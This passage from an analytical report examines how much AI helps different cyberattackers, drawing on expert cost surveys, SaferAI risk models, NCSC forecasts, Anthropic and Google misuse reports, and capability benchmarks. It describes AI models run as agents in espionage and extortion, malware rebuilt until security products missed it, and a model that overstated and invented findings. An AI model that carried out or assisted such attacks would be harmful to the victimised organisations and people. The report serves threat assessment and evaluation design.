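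Dropping the labels seems better for designing a test, because the assessor can specify the goal directly. Labels are more useful for judging how much the result matters, which depends on which real attackers have that goal and what they can already do without AI. But an operation may need more than one label for this. Handala presents itself as a hacktivist group, for example, but a test of break-in skills should use a state's hackers as the comparison.

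## Expert estimates of cost and AI uplift by type of attacker

When attackers' own records are missing, researchers can ask experts. Google DeepMind, the research organisation SaferAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have each published estimates that break attacks down by phase or activity. Google DeepMind's experts estimated the cost of past attacks, assuming the attackers used no AI. SaferAI and the NCSC estimated how much AI would help different kinds of attacker.

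### Pricing 13 famous attacks

For an appendix to their framework, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 13 attacks since 2010 that did, or could have done, exceptional damage. Two hit infrastructure (Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid), and three were destructive or ransomware attacks (WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service). Four were espionage (Duqu 2.0, SolarWinds, the theft of files from the US government's personnel office, and the Storm-0558 group's intrusion at Microsoft). The rest were data breaches at Target, Anthem, Equifax and Marriott.

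Ten offensive security experts at Google each assessed two of these attacks. For every kill chain phase, they read what the attackers had done and achieved, and estimated how many days a Google expert of median skill would need to do the same without AI and how much that person would spend on equipment and infrastructure. They gave ranges instead of single figures, a method taken from Haga, Meland and Sindre's *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (2020). For seven of the attacks, two experts made estimates, read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented anonymously.

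The researchers priced labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounts for at least 10% of the total cost. A phase below that share is not counted as a bottleneck, even if it usually fails.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
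| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | | 11.00% | $16,500 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

The seven average cost shares seem to cover all 13 attacks, since they add up to about 100%. The appendix describes the averages for weaponization and reconnaissance as covering only the attacks where the phase was a bottleneck. That can't be true of the whole list, because four of the averages are below 10%, which is too low for a bottleneck. If the averages do cover all 13 attacks, weaponization accounted for about half the cost in the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck, since it accounted for less than 10% in the other four.

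On these averages, AI that halved the cost of weaponization would cut the cost of an attack by 18%, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%.

### How much depends on SolarWinds

In the SolarWinds campaign, spies hid a backdoor in updates to a popular network management program, which gave them a way into many of its users' networks. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500. If the averages cover all 13 attacks, that phase cost about $6.6 million in SolarWinds, or 13 years of one expert's time. The phase made up about 97% of the campaign's total cost.

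The appendix doesn't explain the figure. Preparation was a small share of the total most likely because one backdoor gave the spies access to many networks, and they then had to work through their chosen victims one by one.

SolarWinds also changes the ranking of the phases. Actions on objectives is by far the most expensive phase in average dollars, with 63% of the total, but its share falls to about 5% without SolarWinds. The average of each attack's percentage shares changes much less when SolarWinds is removed, because it counts every attack equally, however much the attack cost.

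The experts probably left out most of the work of reading stolen data. Their average of $16,500 pays for about eight working days at $500,000 a year. The attacks included in that average include the theft of personnel records on millions of US government employees, which nobody could read in eight days. The figures would therefore not reflect the main bottleneck for an intelligence service that is short of analysts.

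### Whose costs these are

The sample has no hacktivist case. In an earlier step, Rodriguez and colleagues used Mandiant's records to list what makes denial-of-service attacks difficult: generating enough traffic, getting past filters, keeping the attack going and hiding its source. The list didn't include publicity, and the ten experts didn't estimate the cost of any item on it.

Ransomware is almost as poorly covered. The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya, so the attack on Ireland's health service is the only ordinary criminal case in that group. At least eight of the 13 attacks are state operations, and most of those are unusually ambitious. The researchers report that costs were spread more evenly across phases in the data breaches than in other attacks, but they don't publish averages for each type.

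All 13 attacks also succeeded, but a real crew has to pay for its failed attempts too. Most attempts by LockBit's affiliates failed.

The salary of $500,000 is about 17 times the $30,000 used earlier for a Russian cyber expert. Using a lower salary would reduce the total cost, and it could also change each phase's share unless labour were the only cost. Suppose one phase takes 100 working days and another requires $50,000 of purchases. The first phase makes up 80% of their combined cost at Google's rate, but only 19% at the Russian rate. The experts' skill also matters, because an ordinary affiliate may be unable to carry out some phases.

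### How SaferAI calculates risk

Murray and colleagues, who published SaferAI's models in December 2025, estimated the harm to victims instead of the cost to attackers. For each scenario, the expected harm in a year is

$$H = A \times n \times P \times D$$

where *A* is the number of attackers, *n* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage from each success. To find *P*, the team multiplied together the chances of success for each ATT&CK tactic the attack needs.

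In the scenario of a ransomware attack on a small firm, for example, the attacker's chances without AI are 60% for getting in, 50% for running the malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for doing the damage. Multiplied together, these give a success rate of about 11%. The victim pays after roughly 30% of successful attacks, so about one attempt in 30 ends in a ransom. This 30% payment rate is about twice what LockBit 4.0's affiliates achieved.

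Because the factors multiply, small improvements add up quickly. If AI raised all four by 20%, the expected harm would double.

The team built nine scenarios and estimated the harm in each without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

| Scenario | RAND tier | Method | Change in harm with the AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | OC1 | Phishing, then altered payment details | Largest increase |
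| Data theft and extortion | OC2 | Purchased passwords | Increase |
| Initial access broker | OC2 | Phishing and password-stealing malware | Increase |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Rented or purpose-built botnet, sometimes with a ransom demand | Increase |
| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Flaw in a public-facing application | Increase |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Flaw in a public-facing application | Decrease |
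| Sabotage, small power company | OC4 | From office network to control systems | Increase |
| Sabotage, large power company | OC4 | From office network to control systems | Increase |
| Espionage against an arms manufacturer | OC5 | Malware that keeps rewriting itself | Decrease |

The increase does not consistently rise or fall with the attacker's tier. This is only weak evidence that resources don't matter, because the scenarios also differ in target and method. The team also left out scenarios where it expected AI to make little difference.

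Two pairs of scenarios keep the attacker the same and change only the size of the victim. With ransomware, AI led to clearly more attackers and more successful attacks against small firms, but made little difference for large ones. With sabotage, AI increased the number of attackers relatively more for large power companies, but increased successful attacks more for small ones.

The denial-of-service scenario represents hacktivism poorly. Its attackers are a crime syndicate with up to $1 million to spend, whereas the attack traffic in the Swiss campaign would have cost a few thousand dollars to rent. The model also counts only economic harm, so it doesn't treat newspaper coverage as a gain for a group that wants it.

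### One human panel and five simulated experts

Only the estimates for ransomware against small firms come from a panel of people. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Nine took part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve, such as finding a particular flaw in a web server.

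Some experts doubted that a lack of technical skill was what kept people out of ransomware, citing LockBit, which used to ask new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. LockBit later cut its fee to $777, so such a barrier can also fall without AI. Others expected AI to help the weaker crews at this tier more than the strong ones, which would raise the average even if the best crews gained nothing.

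The experts disagreed widely about how much AI would help attackers move through a network. A model that can work through long sequences of trial and error could save an intruder hours, but its repeated failures might set off alarms. The experts disagreed even more about whether AI would get more victims to pay. It might find more damaging files or write more persuasively, but whether a victim pays may depend on company policy and professional negotiators instead.

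For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The team compared the two methods on the one scenario that both covered. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large. The estimated increases for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, though one comparison can't show by how much.

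### The tactics that gained most

The report's summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the tactics where AI helped most, and the detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. AI did not help the same tactic most in every scenario, and in some scenarios the chance of gaining access fell.

The ranking partly reflects how the team built the models. The team sometimes set Reconnaissance and Resource Development (preparing tools and infrastructure) to a 100% chance of success, because an attack can't start without them. AI can't raise a success rate that is already 100%, so if it improved the research, the benefit would show up elsewhere in the model, perhaps as a more convincing phishing email. The models are therefore not evidence against the Google experts' finding that preparation is expensive.

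Neither benchmark tests deception. The large increase for phishing is based on the simulated experts' judgement that AI already writes convincing personal emails, which a score on hacking puzzles can't confirm.

### Why AI seemed to make espionage less harmful

In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell when the attackers gained the AI of 2025. The simulated experts thought that current tools would hinder or mislead such skilled operators, but acknowledged that a top state team could avoid most of this trouble, so they made only small reductions. Because the factors are multiplied together, however, a 10% fall in each would lower the total by 34%.

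The way the team turned ranges into averages made the fall larger. For quantities, it used a distribution whose mean depends on the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 100, which gives a mean of about 24. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value with AI but narrows the range to between 7 and 15, the mean drops to about 10, and the expected harm more than halves. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed ranges like this, and give it as one reason expected harm fell for both espionage and ransomware against large firms.

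The fall therefore probably results from the method, since a state can choose not to use a tool that doesn't help. The scenario also ends when the data leaves the network, so it omits the sorting and translation, where language models could save an intelligence service the most work.

### How old the benchmarks are

The team's "state of the art" was already slightly out of date in 2025. The team defined it as scores of 55% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and 12.5% on BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find real software flaws that companies paid researchers to report. The BountyBench score was old because nobody had added newer models to the public ranking, and the team says this probably made its estimates too low.

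Scores were also rising quickly. The study's best Cybench score was more than four times GPT-4o's 12.5% from May 2024. In December 2026 Britain's NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which points to rapid progress in the most advanced models. The estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task therefore probably fit today's models better than those labelled state of the art. Estimated harm is again considerably higher for such an AI than at the state-of-the-art level, although for espionage the chance of success hardly changes.

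### The British forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years. It used a four-level scale: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. The NCSC bases its forecasts on classified intelligence as well as public and industry sources.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
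|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The table groups attackers by skill more than by purpose. It puts ransomware crews in the same column as medium-sized spy agencies, so it can't show any difference between them. The ratings also measure each group's gain relative to its own earlier ability, so hacktivists could gain the most at phishing and still be worse at it than a state.

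The agency expected every group to benefit at exfiltration, partly because AI can summarise data quickly and pick out what is worth stealing. It also thought attackers would almost certainly analyse stolen data faster. Of the three sets of estimates, only the agency's clearly emphasises collection triage, though it lists the benefit under theft.

The agency thought attackers would still depend on human experts for malware, exploits and movement through networks. It saw a realistic possibility that a few states had enough malware of their own to train a specialised model.

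NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted that the most important development would be AI that finds software flaws and turns them into working attacks. Sixteen months earlier, the agency had expected AI to give most skilled attackers little help with this. In 2025, it expected skilled groups to find more unknown flaws by 2027, and attackers in general to exploit known ones faster. It thought novices and hacktivists would get help with gathering information and causing disruption, probably through tools that more skilled criminals sell as a service. The forecast doesn't cover influence operations, so it omits much of what hacktivists are trying to achieve.

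In both forecasts, the agency expected only states with money, expertise and good training data to achieve the most advanced uses of AI. That limit now looks weaker, because an attacker who can download a capable model doesn't need a private collection of malware to train one. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency blames the spread of AI-driven attacks since September largely on freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But the agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities, which fits its forecast that AI would mainly improve existing methods.

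NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* has since extended the agency's forecast to 2028. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency thinks attackers will probably use AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that attacks on critical infrastructure could include AI-powered ransomware, so the agency's concern isn't limited to states.

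### Where the estimates agree

The three methods measure different things. The Google survey shows where an attacker's money would go, SaferAI's models show where AI would increase harm, and the NCSC's forecasts show where AI would make attackers more capable.

| Part of the attack | Share of cost, Rodriguez and colleagues | Gain from AI, Murray and colleagues | NCSC, 2024 | NCSC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
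| Researching the target | 19% | Sometimes fixed at 100%, so no gain possible | Moderate uplift or uplift | AI already in use |
| Building tools and exploits | 36% | Sometimes fixed at 100%, so no gain possible | Minimal to moderate | Most important change expected |
| Getting in | 18% | Among the largest | Uplift or significant uplift for phishing | Faster use of known flaws |
| Moving through the network | No separate figure | Among the largest in the detailed results | None or minimal | No separate forecast |
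| Stealing and using data | Part of the 18% for actions on objectives | Not among the largest | Uplift for all | AI already in use |

The sources agree most about the early part of an attack. Research and weaponization account for more than half the average cost in the Google survey, and by 2025 the NCSC expected AI to have its most important effect on exploits. The largest gains SaferAI estimates include getting in and running code, which depend on how well the attacker has prepared in those early phases. SaferAI and the NCSC also agree that AI helps unskilled attackers with phishing.

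These estimates aren't fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. SaferAI started from Rodriguez and colleagues' list of attack types. The language models it used to simulate experts may also have been trained on published forecasts like the NCSC's.

The sources disagree most about how much AI helps attackers move through a network. In 2024 the NCSC expected almost no help there, while in SaferAI's detailed results it was among the five tactics that gained most. But most of those results came from simulated experts, whose responses also predicted that a well-segmented network would stop an intruder however good the AI was, and the human panel was split. The Google survey doesn't help resolve this because it has no separate figure for movement through the network. This gap is serious for ransomware crews because moving through networks may be the scarce skill that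 earns affiliates 80% of the ransom.

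## Reports of real attackers using AI

The expert estimates do not settle how much AI helps intruders once they are inside a network. Companies that run AI models have some direct evidence, because they can see what attackers ask the models to do. The most detailed cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and gives each group it investigates a label beginning with GTG.

### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign

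Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group behind it, GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

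The attackers used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets the model run commands, and connected it to mostly open-source security tools. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved three later steps: attacking a system after scanning it, using stolen passwords to move further into the network, and deciding which data to take and keep.

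This supervision could take very little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and exploring the network behind it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, the model spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Together, the two examples took three to ten hours of machine work and seven to 30 minutes of human work. At that ratio, one person could supervise 20 or more such jobs at once. A state might want this because it can have far more implants than its operators can use, as the NSA did in its GENIE programme.

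The model worked most independently on the stolen data. At one technology company it searched databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value, and people reviewed the results only before approving what to take. SaferAI's espionage scenario leaves out this step, collection triage. Anthropic doesn't report how much valuable material the model missed, but it reports that the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Its findings included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so people had to check them.

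The campaign was also conspicuous. At its peak the model made several requests per second, whereas Volt Typhoon's operators visit a network briefly and erase their traces. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. A spy who uses a company's model therefore faces a new risk of being exposed, because the company can watch the whole operation and warn the victims.

### Doubts about the 80% to 90%

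Outside security researchers questioned the account when it appeared. One complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as server addresses) that would let other investigators look for the same attackers.

The percentage is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, and ordinary software such as QTFY's scanning platform can score highly on these measures too.

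The share of the work that AI does can also differ from the share of the cost that it saves. Suppose a campaign takes people 100 hours, of which 85 are routine work at $30 an hour and 15 need a specialist at $200 an hour. The total cost is $5,550. If AI takes over the routine work for almost nothing, it replaces 85% of the hours but saves about 46% of the cost.

Three Anthropic researchers, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), later added in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the model exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys from internal systems and used them to move through the victim's cloud network. They also write that a person directed the final download of data, although in the original database example the model downloaded the results itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, call the campaign part of a "critical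 turning point", but they rely on Anthropic's account, so they don't confirm it independently.

### State-linked operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes indicators of compromise for several of them. One group, GTG-20006, behaved like the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI for tasks ranging from phishing to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

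The group's most important use of AI may have been replacing exposed malware. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's tools and rebuilt those that were recognised until the products missed them. In an earlier example, a 10% chance of exposing a $200,000 toolkit had an expected cost of $20,000. If AI could rebuild the toolkit for $10,000, the expected cost would fall to $1,000, and defenders would achieve much less by learning to recognise it. Anthropic says attackers can outpace detection this way "at least in theory", but doesn't report how long the rebuilt tools went undetected.

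A second group, GTG-10007, used AI to search around the clock for unknown flaws (zero-days). Its operators spoke Chinese and included two undergraduates. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though a possible flaw isn't yet a working attack. Some of the group's other findings worked in its own test lab. The group also ran 13 AI agents that collected public material, such as US military documents, which another program summarised and scored.

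### Extortion: GTG-2002 and ShinyHunters

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, GTG-2002, who may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker used Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access systems, help with live break-ins and disguise malware. Like Cl0p in its MOVEit campaign, the attacker stole data without encrypting it.

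The model then did the work that had taken the attacker four days in the LockBit attack on the Swiss victim. It read the stolen financial records, suggested how much to demand and wrote ransom notes that mentioned the victim's figures and the regulations it might have broken. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 but were occasionally higher. The model also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals.

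Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid. At the 19% payment rate Coveware recorded for data theft in the third quarter of 2025, about three of the 17 victims would have paid. The case shows that AI can take over the reading and writing in extortion, but it doesn't show that victims became more willing to pay.

The attacker's skill level is also unclear. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills, but Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the attacker gave the model detailed instructions on methods. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic said a single sophisticated attacker could now do what might have taken a team. If he is right, the case is better evidence of AI helping a skilled attacker do more work than of it turning a beginner into a hacker.

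By 2026, criminals were using AI to reach many victims through one supplier, as Cl0p had done with MOVEit. Anthropic suspects several of these attackers were affiliates of ShinyHunters. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, that operation also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

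### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Single cases can't show what most attackers do, so Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. They chose accounts with enough detail to match to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and recorded 13,873 uses of them.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any form of defence evasion | 84.4% |
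| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Hiding or disguising code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

The low figure for movement through networks doesn't settle the experts' disagreement. Many of these people may have written malware without ever breaking into an organisation, so they would have had no network to move through. The analysis also groups accounts by risk rather than motive, so it can't show whether spies and extortionists asked for different things.

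Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Intent, skill, links to known attackers and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how much the interface allows the user to automate |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or possible harm |

An account that gets 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact has a total score of 55. Multiplying the three numbers would give zero, as in SaferAI's model, where an attack that fails causes no harm. Guru and colleagues add them so that someone who has written working malware but has no known victim still gets attention. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether its attacks will succeed.

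Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found that the 54 accounts that used AI to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference may come from how the score is calculated, because it takes into account how much harm a request could do.

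The evidence that attackers now use AI later in an intrusion is weaker than the rise in scores suggests. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that phishing fell by 8.6% and account discovery (finding out which user accounts a network has) rose by 8.9%. If these are relative changes, 100 instances of phishing in the first half would have become about 91 in the second, and 100 instances of account discovery about 109. Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle and found that most AI use still came early in an attack.

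### Google's catalogue and the first automated campaigns

Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. The data seem to come mainly from the use of Google's Gemini models by known state-backed groups in over 20 countries, so they say little about criminals or hacktivists. The researchers give examples for each phase but no totals by phase:

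- In reconnaissance, attackers looked up published flaws, defence organisations and the staff of their targets.
- In weaponization, they added encryption to malware and invented company profiles.
- In delivery and exploitation, they wrote more persuasive emails for payment fraud.
- In later phases, they mostly asked for help with particular commands and programs.

Most of this resembles what an ordinary programmer or office worker asks a chatbot. By 2026 some uses were more ambitious. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. They planned to use it on many targets at once, but Google told the software's maker and may have stopped them. The flaw let them skip the second login check, but they would still have needed stolen passwords. Google inferred AI involvement from the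 style of the code, which included an invented severity rating.

The same report describes state groups using AI to reduce shared fixed costs. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test attack code. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to help write software that probably manages a relay network.

Later in the year, Google reported faster and more independent attacks. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from the second quarter in which a criminal planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The criminal ran the AI agents used in the theft on another organisation's cloud servers, so that organisation probably paid for the computing. Access to a company's network already costs a few hundred dollars on average, and more thefts like this could lower the price.

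*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. It watches for security fixes in widely used software, identifies the flaw each fix repairs, then writes an attack and launches it without human involvement. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google hasn't named a group or a state, so the motive is unknown.

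Such a system threatens organisations that are slow to install updates. It leaves obvious traces, so it suits attackers who exploit many targets at once better than spies who need to stay hidden. Even so, Otto reports that a China-linked group was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly count had averaged 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. The count doesn't show how many AI helped to find. AI also produces a lot of useless attack code. After developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work.

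### Hacktivists and influence operations

There is little evidence on hacktivists, but Anthropic reports a case from spring 2026 in which a single French-speaking person, GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The attacker tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them. AI helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, which worked on at least four websites. The attacker stole access keys to AI accounts and used them to run the campaign for a month without paying for the model.

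The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions and a mailbox with 15,000 messages. The attacker combined such material with older leaks in a search engine where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. This was a hack-and-leak operation, which NoName057(16) has shown little ability to carry out. But we can't tell from one case how many hacktivists could do the same, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the leak attracted any attention.

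Influence operations give some evidence of how much AI helps with publicity, although states and commercial firms, not hacktivists, run most of the known ones. In one of the nine that Anthropic describes, a French advertising company published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles drew little visible response. The poor results are partly because Anthropic stopped some operations before they could build an audience. The operations with the widest reach used existing state media, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast pro-Russian material. Google also found no breakthrough from AI in influence operations as of May 2026. AI makes content cheaper to produce, but most of these operators still lacked an audience.

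### The three kinds of attacker compared

| Phase | Espionage: GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 | Extortion: GTG-2002 and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Hacktivism: GTG-50029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People decided | Scans and leaked keys suggested victims | One person with a political aim |
| Preparing tools | Rebuilt malware after detection | Disguised malware, searched apps for keys | Developed a new attack on websites |
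| Getting in and moving around | AI did most of the work in GTG-1002 | AI helped with live break-ins and later ran some almost alone | AI agents scouted targets and reviewed code |
| Reading stolen data | Sorted it by intelligence value | Estimated what each victim could pay | Built a searchable database of people |
| Using the result | People chose what to keep | AI wrote demands | Published the data on leak sites |

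The attackers used AI in similar ways until they had the data, and then each wanted something different from the data. Anthropic's conclusion that state and non-state attackers now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication seems too strong. The hacktivist broke into websites, while GTG-20006 compromised at least three hotel WiFi providers to reach the devices of Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were unusual. Still, the cases support describing attackers by their goals when deciding how to test a model's ability to read stolen files.

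### What AI companies can't see

Anthropic can see what an attacker asks Claude to do and, when Claude runs the commands, what happens next. It can't see work that the attacker gives to another company's model or to a model on their own computer, so a phase missing from Anthropic's records may have happened elsewhere. The exploit_agent system, for example, used both commercial and locally run models. Google's reports also draw on Mandiant's investigations, which show attacks from the victim's side. OpenAI publishes misuse reports too. Jackson and colleagues cite one from June 2025, along with reports from Anthropic and Google, as evidence that complex attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

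Undetected accounts are a larger problem for comparing phases. A request to hide malware looks suspicious, but a request to summarise a thousand emails looks like office work. If Anthropic caught 80% of the accounts that wrote malware but only 20% of those that read stolen documents, its figures would overstate malware writing relative to document reading by a factor of four. The analysis of 832 accounts, the largest set of public figures, also relies on ATT&CK, which has no tactic for collection triage. It is therefore least able to measure the phase where AI may help spies most.

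None of these reports measures how much AI saved the attackers. That would require knowing how long the same attackers would have taken without AI, or whether they would have attacked at all. Klein's comparison with a team is an informed judgement, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. Controlled tests can compare performance with and without AI, but only on the tasks the testers choose.

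## Controlled tests of AI models: which attacker's work they measure

Testers tend to choose tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as retrieving a hidden piece of text or taking over an administrator's account. Published tests therefore cover some phases of an attack, such as exploiting a software flaw, much better than others, such as persuading a hospital to pay a ransom. They follow four main designs: isolated puzzles, searches for flaws in real software, simulated networks, and trials that compare people with and without AI.

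### Isolated puzzles

The most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find a hidden string of text (the flag) by solving a self-contained security problem. Rodriguez and colleagues, who also ran the Google survey on the cost of famous attacks, gave 50 of these challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time. The challenges came from the private library of the testing company Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The model could use up to 30 commands on each challenge.

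Gemini solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

| Skill | Success rate | Implied number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding discovery and attribution) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploitation of flaws | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The last column is inferred. If each challenge belongs to one group, these are the only whole numbers that fit the percentages and add up to 11 of 50. The groups were so small that solving one more exploitation challenge would have doubled Gemini's exploitation score. The researchers suggest that Gemini did better at operational security because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. The ranking may therefore reflect the format of the challenges more than the difficulty of the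 real work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a suite of 95 isolated tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The suite can now hardly distinguish between the best models, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

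Most of these tasks involve taking programs apart, attacking websites, breaking encryption or exploiting flaws. Groups like Cl0p, and state groups that find their own zero-days, do this work to prepare their attacks. Hacktivists who flood websites and ransomware affiliates who buy access need almost none of it. The later phases get little attention. Under actions on objectives, Rodriguez and colleagues list only techniques for getting data out of a network.

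### Flaws in real software

Some tests use real programs instead of puzzles. AI companies report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes tests based on the Firefox browser and open-source software. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but much worse than another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, at exploiting them. A later model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic reported.

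OpenAI's models improved in a similar way. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, could find flaws and build parts of an attack but couldn't carry out a complete one against a hardened target. By September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise attacks on them with little human direction, if it had suitable tools and access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model introduced in November and trained specifically to find and confirm exploitable flaws. AISI tried several recent models on a test version of its own systems, and each found something worth fixing.

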